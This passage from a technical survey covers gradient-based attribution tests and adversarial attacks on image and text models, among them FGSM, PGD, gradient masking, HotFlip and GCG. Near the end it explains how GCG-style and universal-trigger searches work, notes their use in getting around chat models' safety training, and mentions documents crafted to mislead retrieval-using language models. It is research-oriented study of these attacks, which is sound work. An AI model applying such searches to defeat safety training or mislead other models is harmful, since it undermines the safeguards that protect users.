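| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.76 | 10.08 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 93.27 | 10.02 |

The first two columns match because, as with input reduction, accuracy stays the same whenever the search preserves the network's predictions. The table shows that 51 pixels are nearly always enough to preserve them. Average confidence rose slightly, by 0.012 to 0.035.

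Four people tried to classify 100 of these images, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels, they got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see full CIFAR-10 images. With 30% of the pixels they got 40.0% right, and with 50% they got 68.2%. Everyone saw the smallest subsets first, so memory may have helped with the larger ones, but it can't have affected the result at 5%.

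Carter and colleagues call this failure overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that are meaningless to people. When they applied Batched Gradient SIS to ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of a photograph's pixels, or about 8,200, to reach a confidence threshold of 90%. The average by class ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels that were kept mostly showed the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

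Poor calibration explains only part of this. After temperature scaling, the average subset for ResNet18 grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image, which is still far too little for a person to recognize. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but the second average covers only the 23 of 10,000 test images that still reached 99% confidence.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small harmful changes to its input, did not remove the problem either. Carter and colleagues found similar pixel subsets in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

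Pixel subsets selected using one network are usually misclassified by other networks. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of the 5% pixel subsets selected using it. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, had an accuracy of 25.8%, while ResNet20 and VGG16 had accuracies of 29.2% and 27.5%. Reduced SNLI hypotheses transferred much better between models.

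Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that can each support a prediction, and that each network learns to rely on different ones. The search itself could also explain the low transfer between networks. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and a search that uses only one network at every step may settle on a combination that works only for that network.

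### Edges and centres

On ImageNet, the pixel subsets cluster along the borders of the photographs. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds, since the labelled object is often near the centre.

On CIFAR-10, the location of the remaining pixels depended on the search as well as on the network. The gradient search and the exhaustive search each removed one pixel at a time from the same images, using the same ResNet18. The gradient search left pixels mainly near the edges, but the exhaustive search did not. The exhaustive search would take too long on ImageNet, so it is not known whether it would also leave pixels mainly near the edges there.

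Saturation might explain the difference if it gives the object's pixels low scores, so the gradient search removes them early. Carter and colleagues were surprised that the most salient pixels in ImageNet images were often removed first, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Even with exhaustive search, the locations of the selected pixels can be misleading. For ResNet20, they clustered along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues suspected that removing different pixels often gave exactly the same confidence, so a fixed tie-breaking rule decided the order of removal. When they added random noise with a variance of $10^{-12}$ to the network's outputs, the selected pixels moved towards the centre.

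They argue that both searches are valid because the network classifies every subset at the required confidence. This shows that each subset is enough for the prediction. But even if a border subset is enough, the centre might be enough too, and the network might use both when it classifies the whole photograph.

### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tested two partial remedies and judged them by whether they made the sufficient subsets larger. They chose this measure because people classified images more accurately when they could see more pixels.

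An ensemble averages the raw scores of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks reached 96.07% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.17% for one network, and needed larger subsets than any of its members. This follows from the low transfer between networks, because if each network responds to different pixels, a subset has to include pixels that work for several of them. But the larger subset could be several meaningless ones combined, so its size is weak evidence that the ensemble uses more sensible features.

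Input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero during both training and testing, also led to larger subsets. ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary test images fell by about one percentage point, to 94.15%, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the dataset with corruptions such as blur and noise, rose from 75.08% to 80.35%. Carter and colleagues suggest that randomly removing pixels disrupts the fragile patterns a network would otherwise learn.

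### How the choice of pixels reveals the class

To test whether the subsets contain real information about the classes, Carter and colleagues reduced every training image to its selected 5% of pixels, trained new networks from scratch on the reduced images, and tested them on reduced test images. ResNet18 reached 94.96% accuracy, almost the same as with full images. The researchers conclude that the selected pixels carry valid statistical signals in the dataset, and that the small subsets are not just a result of network overconfidence.

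Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, point out that in any experiment of this kind, the shape of a mask can reveal the class even if the pixel values reveal nothing. In their example, the class depends on whether an object is on the left or right of the image. A good attribution method marks the object, and the experimenter removes all of it, leaving a grey hole. A newly trained network can then classify the images perfectly from the position of the hole.

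The same thing happens when one keeps the marked pixels and removes the rest, because their position still indicates the side. Rong and colleagues express the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable tells about another. For a class $C$, a mask $M$ and the image $\mathbf{x}'$ after filling,

$$I(\mathbf{x}'; C) = I(C; \mathbf{x}' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid \mathbf{x}')$$

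The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can become. On the right, the first term is the information in the pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. The middle term is the information in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask would still add once the filled image is known. If the removed pixels all have one reserved colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is zero and all of the mask's information counts towards the left side.

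To measure the leak, they trained a ResNet-18 only on black-and-white masks of CIFAR-10 images, which showed the positions of the chosen pixels but not their values. The masks came from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass), and versions of these methods that combine results from several noisy copies of an image. With masks from one of the methods, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

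The values of the kept pixels can also leak the class. Most photographs contain a few bluish pixels. If the search tends to keep them whenever the first network predicts "ship", a new network can learn that blue dots mean "ship", even if blue was unimportant in the original photographs. Under the formula above, this would count as information in the pixel values, so hiding the mask's shape would not remove it.

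### What the retraining result can support

Carter and colleagues chose pixels that support the class the network predicted, so that the true label of a misclassified image would not influence the selection. But the selection still contains information about the first network's prediction, which is correct more than 92% of the time on CIFAR-10.

If new networks mostly recover that prediction, their accuracy should depend on which network chose the pixels. Carter and colleagues tested every combination of their three networks, and the results follow this pattern closely. Each row below is for one network that chose pixels, and the last three columns show the accuracy of new networks trained on the pixels it chose.

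| Pixels chosen by | Its accuracy on full images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

A new ResNet20 classified 94.88% of images correctly using 51 pixels chosen by ResNet18, but only 92.52% using all 1,024. It is hard to see how removing 95% of an image could help unless the choice of pixels carries information about ResNet18's classifications. ResNet18's accuracy dropped to 92.53% when ResNet20 chose the pixels. Carter and colleagues read these figures as evidence that the signals don't depend on the network used to find them. Leaked information from the selecting network better explains the near-constant accuracy within each row.

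Tests on full images support the same conclusion. When Carter and colleagues trained with standard data augmentation (random crops and flips), networks trained on selected pixels classified only 11% to 14% of full images correctly, compared with 21% to 37% for networks trained on random pixels. Carter and colleagues caution that full images are out-of-distribution for all these networks, though this disadvantages both groups.

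Random pixels give a better estimate of how much information sparse pixels contain about the class, because a random mask can't itself reveal the class. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image reached 50% to 54% accuracy. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of pixels reached 64.5%, compared with 71.4% for the selected 10% and 77.2% for an existing network on full photographs. Sparse pixels therefore contain substantial information about the class, far more than people can use, and selecting the pixels adds only about seven points on ImageNet.

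Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the five most probable. On this measure, random pixels did better than selected ones on ImageNet, at 85.4% against 83.7%. This suggests that selection gained those seven points by helping the new network find one particular label, and that random pixels preserve more of the photograph's general content. With ResNet50, however, the selected pixels were slightly better on top-5 accuracy too.

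The size of the leak in these subsets is unknown, because Rong and colleagues measured masks from other attribution methods. One could measure it by training a network on the positions of the 51 pixels with their colours removed. Until then, it is doubtful that 5% of a CIFAR-10 image contains nearly all the information a classifier needs. This objection doesn't apply to the findings about the original networks, because they don't depend on retraining. Those networks confidently classify subsets that people can't, and other networks usually fail to classify the same subsets.

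### ROAR and ROAD

Retraining is also a standard way to test attribution methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) describes the original procedure, ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The procedure uses the attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image, removes a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels, trains a new network on the modified images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy counts in the method's favor because it suggests that the removed pixels were important.

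Without retraining, accuracy could drop because the masked images look unlike the training images rather than because important pixels are missing. Retraining adapts the network to the masks, but the test then measures a new network, which can use any remaining information, including information the old one did not use. If two pixels carry the same information and the old network relied on only one, removing that one may not lower the new network's accuracy.

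ROAR has the same leak because it fills removed pixels with a fixed value. Rong and colleagues therefore designed ROAD, which makes the mask hard to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 to each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together, then adds a little noise.

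The new fill made the test more consistent. Eight attribution methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. The new fill raised it to 0.61. Results with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal, so ROAD skips the retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

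Song and colleagues found a bias that affects both the ROAR and ROAD tests. They blurred the attribution maps with standard filters that use neither the image nor the network, so the blurred maps can't contain more information about the network than the originals. One of the filters, a Gaussian blur, still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78.

Blurring works because the mask then removes connected patches. Scattered pixels are easy to reconstruct from their surroundings, but a missing patch can remove a whole beak or wing. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28.2% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. ROAR would rate the rectangle as far better, even though neither mask depends on the network's reasoning. The same effect complicates the comparison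 of random and selected pixels on ImageNet, because the selected pixels cluster near the borders.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, point out that ROAR can also miss real differences between methods. Suppose two images differ clearly at two pixels, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. Accuracy falls only when both pixels are removed, so a method that ranks them in the right order gets the same score as one that reverses them. They instead move the whole image in the direction opposite to the attribution, then use an image-generating model to make the result look natural again.

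### Where image gradients point

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test gradients specifically. They ranked pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted label's raw score. They then trained one network on images that kept only the top $k$ percent of pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom $k$ percent. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

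$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A positive value means that the pixels with large gradients are more useful for the task. A random ranking should score zero on average.

DiffROAR scores for standard networks varied widely. They were positive for a small network on photographs of house numbers and often no better than random on pictures of clothes. For larger ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, they were negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had mostly positive scores on all four datasets, and training against larger perturbations increased the scores.

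DiffROAR compares two masked datasets, so leaks can partly cancel, but the leaks need not be equal when $k$ is small. More convincing evidence comes from a dataset in which we know which part of each image identifies the class. Shah and colleagues stacked two blocks in each image, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and one with a fixed pattern unrelated to the class. They randomly placed the digit at the top or the bottom. Standard networks classified 99.99% of these images correctly, and erasing the fixed pattern almost never changed a prediction. Even so, their gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

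When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of standard networks also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that a gradient marks places where useful features appear in other images of the dataset, a problem they call feature leakage, which is unrelated to the leak through masks. They prove this for a simplified case, in which the signal can appear in any of several blocks and the network has one very wide hidden layer. The gradient is equally large at every block where the signal can appear, and zero at blocks that never contain it.

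That proof covers only the size of the gradient, and gradient times input would do much better in the same case. The blocks without the signal contain only weak noise, or zeros in the simplest version, so multiplying by the input makes their scores small or zero. This would help less in the stacked images, because the fixed pattern also has bright pixels. The DiffROAR results are therefore more direct evidence against gradient maps than against Batched Gradient SIS, which uses gradient times input and also checks its final subset on the network.

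A network can have sensible gradients on real photographs and still confidently classify a nearly empty image. The gradient describes how the network responds to a full image, while a subset search looks for any few pixels that keep the prediction. The success of adversarially trained networks is therefore consistent with the small pixel subsets that Carter and colleagues found in one of them.

### Blacked-out pixels and vision transformers

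A masked image contains the fill as well as the remaining pixels, and the network responds to both. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and classified the masked photographs with a ResNet-50. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the black squares resemble. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original one.

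This bias also affects attribution methods that hide parts of an image. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, which scores regions by hiding many combinations of them. They ran it with eight different colours filling the hidden regions. For the ResNet, the top-ranked regions overlapped across colours only slightly more than randomly chosen regions would. Training the ResNet on images with half the squares removed reduced the bias.

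The original Inception v3 had an accuracy of 0.75% when a random 10% of the pixels were kept, so grey filling normally destroys a prediction. The small subsets that Carter and colleagues found by search are therefore rare exceptions. But the pattern of grey may itself supply some of the evidence for the predicted class, as black squares suggest a crossword. If so, the remaining pixels would not be sufficient on their own, and the network might not rely on them in the full photograph.

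Vision transformers (ViTs) avoid the need to fill in removed parts of an image. They split the image into patches and treat each patch as a token that includes its position, so one can leave out a patch entirely. Jain and colleagues removed patches in this way from the input to a small ViT. The model kept its original prediction for many images even when large parts were missing, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. The results were similar whether or not they had trained the model on incomplete images.

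There is much less evidence of overinterpretation in ViTs than in convolutional networks. Carter and colleagues applied Batched Gradient SIS to one ViT with an ImageNet accuracy of 83.9%. It too could classify a meaningless-looking subset of pixels with at least 90% confidence, but they report no average subset size and no test with people. They also masked pixels instead of leaving out tokens, so the values that replaced the masked pixels may have influenced the result.

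Leaving patch tokens out of a vision transformer (ViT) would be a better test, and it wouldn't need gradients. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the exhaustive search would take 19,306 forward passes, far fewer than for a single CIFAR-10 image. If the ViT still gave confident answers from a few patches of sky or tablecloth, the fill colour and the gradient's ordering could be ruled out as causes.

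## Changing a prediction with gradient-guided edits

An attacker builds an adversarial input by using the gradient to find the edit that raises the loss fastest. In an image, that edit can be very small, so the gradient's first-order approximation of the loss works well.

### One signed step or many small ones

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The approximation puts the rise in loss at $\boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J$, and this sum is largest when every pixel moves the full distance in the direction of its own slope:

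$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J(\mathbf{x}, y)\big), \qquad \boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J = \epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, and it takes one forward and one backward pass. For a two-class model that adds up weighted pixels, it finds the most damaging change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on such a model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that recognises all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes are easy to see, but people can still read the digits because MNIST images are almost purely black and white.

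A single step relies on the slope at the original image. If the loss rises for the first third of the step and then falls, the method overshoots. The iterated form takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\mathbf{x}^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J(\mathbf{x}^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the iterated version to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. Researchers call it the basic iterative method, or projected gradient descent (PGD), which often starts from a random point near the image. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass.

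Goodfellow and colleagues also trained the digit network on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, making new altered images as the network changed. Its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. These results are for the single-step attack, so they don't measure how well the network would resist an iterated one.

### Changing only a few pixels

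An attacker can also limit the number of pixels that change instead of the size of each change. Each chosen pixel can then go all the way to black or white. The first-order estimate of the most that pixel $i$ can add to the loss is

$$\max\left( (1 - x_i)\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}, \; -x_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

where the first term is for turning the pixel white and the second for turning it black. The simplest attack ranks the pixels by this estimate, changes the top few and runs the model again. The second term is the gradient-times-input score divided by the model's confidence in $y$, so a ranking for deletion already contains half of what this attack needs. It also has the same weakness, because a pixel that goes from white to black takes as long a step as a removal. An attacker can reduce the error by changing pixels a little at a time and recomputing the gradient.

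### Success and cost under one budget

A new attack usually looks better than older ones in the paper that introduces it, partly because papers use different models and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gave 102 implementations of 20 attacks the same budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It tested all of them on five CIFAR-10 models, four of which had a defence, and a selection on four ImageNet models.

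The plain success rate says little here, because almost any attack succeeds if the change may be as large as it likes. They therefore plotted each model's accuracy against the permitted size of the change and measured the area $A$ under the curve. A better attack gives a smaller area. They then scaled it:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

$\rho$ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images. $A^*$ is the area for an imaginary attack that takes the smallest successful change found by any method for each image, and $\epsilon_0$ is the size at which that attack leaves no image correctly classified. An attack scores 100% if it always finds the smallest known change. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

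| Attack | Limit on | Success, any size (%) | Optimality (%) | Forward passes | Backward passes | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, one step | Size per pixel | 97.6 | 62.9 | 40 | 20 | 7.9 |
| Basic iterative method | Size per pixel | 99.9 | 94.6 | 999 | 989 | 692.3 |
| APGD (PGD with adaptive steps) | Size per pixel | 100 | 97.5 | 775 | 755 | 711.5 |
| σ-zero | Number of pixels | 100 | 98.4 | 999 | 999 | 292.2 |
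| VFGA | Number of pixels | 94.4 | 80.2 | 388 | 18 | 106.2 |
| PGD with a pixel limit | Number of pixels | 100 | 66.7 | 919 | 901 | 545.0 |

The single-step attack needs more than one pass because the benchmark searches for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the attack works. It ran about ninety times faster than APGD but needed larger changes to the input. VFGA is the fastest of the few-pixel attacks because it stops early, but its success rate fell to 63.6% on ImageNet, where σ-zero reached an optimality of 99.8%.

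Nearly all of the best attacks normalise the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine how far they move, and none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. Results also depend on the implementation. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel, one implementation of APGD had an optimality of 97%, while the original had 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two used different loss functions.

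### Defences that hide the gradient

A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because the gradient is useless. Gradient masking is the second case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways in which a defence can cause it:

- The defence includes a step that has no usable derivative, so the gradient is missing or wrong.
- The defence changes the input or the network at random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next.
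- The defence runs a network many times in a row, so the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Rounding, for example, has no usable derivative. If a model first rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels, a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. A larger change can still push the pixel to the next level and change the prediction. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same problem in networks that store their numbers at low precision. An attacker can build the adversarial input on a full-precision copy, which has smooth gradients, and then use it on the low-precision network.

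Masking can also happen by accident. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score of label $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial S_c} = P_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. When a model gives the right label a probability of exactly 1, all these slopes are zero, and so is the gradient at every pixel. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found such zero gradients in classifiers trained on voting data, which often gave one of their two labels the maximum confidence, and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. A loss that compares raw scores instead of probabilities avoided the problem. This is the saturation that can give an important word a low score, so a gradient-based explanation of these classifiers would have failed too.

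Researchers can detect gradient masking by checking whether attacks follow the expected patterns. According to the checklist in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), iterated attacks should do more damage than single-step ones, white-box attacks should do more than black-box ones, and accuracy should keep falling as the permitted change grows. If an attacker without access to the gradient does better than one with it, the gradient is misleading. *Keep It Real* (2025) used a more direct test on defences that clean images by compressing them. For one defence, replacing the gradient with random noise gave comparable results, which suggests that the real gradient was of little use to the attack.

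Gradient masking has misled many researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference that year and broke seven of them with attacks designed to get around the masking.

### Swapping one character for another

For text, an attacker needs an estimate for each possible swap, since there are no small changes to make. HotFlip, the method that turned "mood" into "mooP", gets all of them from the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ at position $i$ changes the 1 at entry $a$ to a 0 and the 0 at entry $b$ to a 1. The change vector is therefore −1 at $a$, +1 at $b$ and 0 everywhere else, and its dot product with the gradient leaves two terms:

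$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = (\mathbf{e}_b - \mathbf{e}_a) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} J$$

The second form follows because the model gets each embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by a table. This form matches the score for replacing a token instead of deleting it, except that it uses the loss. One backward pass gives a slope for every character of the alphabet at every position, including characters that don't appear there, so comparing all the swaps takes only subtraction.

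Ebrahimi and colleagues treat insertions and deletions as chains of flips. Changing "actor" to "actr" takes two flips, because the fourth position changes from "o" to "r" and the fifth from "r" to padding. Deleting the first letter of "ships" takes five, because every other letter shifts left and padding fills the last position. Insertions work the same way, with later letters moving right. The estimate for the whole edit is the sum of the estimates for its flips.

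Longer chains of flips tend to have larger sums just because they have more terms, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each sum by the length of the change vector, $\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ flips. This length is 2 for "actr" and about 3.2 for "hips". Dividing by it makes the edits easier to compare but doesn't remove the errors that build up from treating flips in the same word as independent.

### Finding several edits that work together

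One flip is often not enough. HotFlip uses a beam search of width $b$. At each step it computes a new gradient for each version of the text, extends that version with the edits that have the highest estimates, and keeps the best $b$ results. The score of a sequence is the sum of its estimates, each taken from the text as it stood before that edit:

$$\text{score}(c_1, c_2, c_3) = \frac{\partial J(\mathbf{x}_0)}{\partial c_1} + \frac{\partial J(\mathbf{x}_1)}{\partial c_2} + \frac{\partial J(\mathbf{x}_2)}{\partial c_3}$$

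With up to $r$ edits and a beam of width $b$, the search needs $O(br)$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the true loss of every flip would instead take $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes, where $L$ is the number of characters in the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. For a 200-character text, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and 20 edits, the gradient-guided search needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, compared with 2.8 million forward passes for measuring every flip.

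Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on AG News, the dataset with the Soweto story. They allowed an edit only if it produced a string outside the vocabulary, so that one real word couldn't become another. On a tenth of the test set, the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, but it changed only 4.18% on average to get a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.5. About 80% of its edits were flips. Even when the wrong label needed a confidence of 0.9, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the texts.

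A second experiment used the full test set, allowed only flips and set no minimum confidence. It compared the ordinary classifier with versions trained on three kinds of altered text:

| Altered text in training | Errors on ordinary text (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27 | 98.16 |
| Noise added to the embeddings | 8.03 | 87.43 |
| Random character changes | 8.60 | 95.63 |
| HotFlip edits | 7.65 | 69.32 |

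Training on HotFlip edits helped most, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Beam search would have taken too long during training, so the training edits came from one backward pass that chose all the flips at once. This made them weaker than the attack.

These edits hardly affected people's accuracy. Crowd workers classified the original stories with a median accuracy of 87.49% and the edited ones with 85.71%, although the classifier got every edited story wrong. A character-level model builds an embedding for any string, including a misspelling, and changing a single letter can move that embedding a long way, as when "local" became "loral" and its nearest neighbour was "moral".

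### Why whole words are harder to swap

HotFlip can swap words in the same way, but this requires rules to preserve the meaning. For a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the words were the same part of speech. They also ruled out stop words and swaps between forms of the same word. Under these rules, HotFlip produced only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the test reviews that the model had classified correctly.

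In one of them, a negative review says that "enigma" is a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the prediction. The rules also exclude many swaps that people would accept as harmless, so the low total doesn't show that word-level models are robust. It does show that the high success rate on characters depended on misspellings, which preserve the meaning and still give the attacker many options.

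### Proposing swaps and then checking them

HotFlip chooses each edit by its estimated effect. Later methods run the model on several candidates at each step, a change that Wu and colleagues trace to AutoPrompt (2020). These methods use the gradient only to shortlist the tokens with the best estimates, then use forward passes to measure the true loss for some or all of the shortlisted swaps. The search keeps the best swap and repeats. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, draws its candidates at random from the shortlist.

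A 10-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow 500,000 single-token swaps. With 512 candidates per step, the search runs the model on about one in a thousand of them. If the gradient badly overestimates a swap's benefit, the search wastes one forward pass but doesn't make the swap. But these tests can't recover a good swap that the gradient left off the shortlist.

Embedding gradients and one-hot gradients give the same estimates for a model that looks up its embeddings in a table, as the HotFlip equation shows. Any improvement from AutoPrompt must therefore come from checking more candidates, although Wu and colleagues also suggest that using embedding gradients makes its estimates more accurate.

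Some methods still use HotFlip's estimate without a shortlist. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests it for editing a model's written reasoning so that another model learns less from it, and applies the highest-scored swap directly. *CamoDocs* (2026) uses the estimate to choose tokens for documents that mislead a language model that uses a search system.

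A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that has the same effect on many inputs, such as making a classifier give the wrong label whatever the text. To find one, a search can average the gradient at the trigger's position over $m$ inputs and score each candidate token $b$ by

$$\mathbf{e}_b \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}} J(\mathbf{x}_k, y_k)$$

A token that raises the loss on half the inputs and lowers it on the rest gets a score near zero. Reversing the sign of the score finds tokens that lower the loss. AutoPrompt used triggers found this way to improve BERT's results on sentiment analysis and natural language inference. Researchers have also used similar searches to get around the safety training of chat models.

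### Why estimates worsen with distance

The estimate for a swap omits the same curvature term as in attribution patching, $\tfrac{1}{2}\, \boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top} H \boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{e}_b - \mathbf{e}_a$ is here the step from one token's embedding to another's. Doubling this step doubles the estimate but quadruples the curvature term. Of two tokens in the same direction, the more distant one gets the higher estimate, so a shortlist ranked by estimate from the whole vocabulary tends to favour the swaps for which the approximation is least reliable.

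GlitchMiner, by Wu and colleagues, searches for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a language model can't handle properly, often because they were rare in its training data. A model asked to repeat such a token usually fails. The method looks for tokens that give the model's next prediction a high entropy. To avoid long steps, it considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token at each step. It estimates the entropy for each neighbour, runs the model on the eight with the highest estimates, and moves to the one with the highest true entropy.

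Across ten models, the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner selected included 612 glitch tokens on average, compared with 553.9 for Magikarp, which looks for unusual embeddings. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, GlitchMiner found 568 and Magikarp found 664. GlitchMiner found fewer glitch tokens when the neighbourhood was larger, and far fewer without a neighbourhood. Checking one candidate per step worked about as well as checking eight.

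Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the approximation fails far from the point where the gradient is computed. The mathematics supports this claim, but the experiment counts glitch tokens and doesn't compare estimated with true entropy. An earlier method relied on the observation that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space. If they do, a search that stays close to the last glitch token it found would do well even with poor entropy estimates.

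### How often the gradient picks a good swap

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, ran a closer test using feature visualisation, which involves writing a text that strongly activates one chosen direction inside a language model to learn what that direction represents. They took prompts from earlier GCG searches on 50 such directions in Gemma 2 2B, drew new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates, and recorded which swaps actually increased the activation.

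A token near the top of the shortlist was not much more likely to help than one near the bottom. But the total gain was concentrated at the top, because a few of the highest-ranked swaps helped a great deal. The link between rank and improvement is much weaker than an attacker would want, though it suits a search that checks many candidates and keeps only the best.

They also tried swapping in tokens that the language model itself predicted as likely. Many of these swaps helped even though the gradient ranked them low. The lowest-ranked helpful swaps mostly involved punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient seemed to undervalue. This result is based on the number of helpful swaps at each rank, not the share of swaps that helped, so it may partly reflect how often the model predicts punctuation.

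A search can also get stuck before it reaches the highest possible activation. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. They also compared GCG with a beam search that uses no gradients and only adds likely next words. GCG reached higher activations on 56.4% of 486 directions, mostly in the early layers, while the beam search did better in the last layers. ADAPT, which starts with a beam search and then mixes gradient-guided swaps with likely words, did better than GCG on 70.4% of the directions and better than the beam search on 84.0%.

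The gradient made even less difference in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024), which compared ways to recover the prompt behind a generated picture. The searches looked for text that CLIP, a model that compares text with images, rated as a close match for the picture. GCG reached higher CLIP scores than most of the other searches, but images made from its prompts were only about as close to the originals as those from a random search, which tried random tokens instead of a shortlist chosen with the gradient. Both searches found prompts nearly as good as their best within the first 25 of 3,000 steps.

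Each method checked 512 candidates per step, enough that even random proposals will often include a good one. CLIP score was also a poor target, which a better gradient estimate would not have fixed. BLIP-2, an ordinary image captioner, got lower CLIP scores than any of the searches, but its captions were closer in meaning to the original prompts.

### What the odd prompts contain

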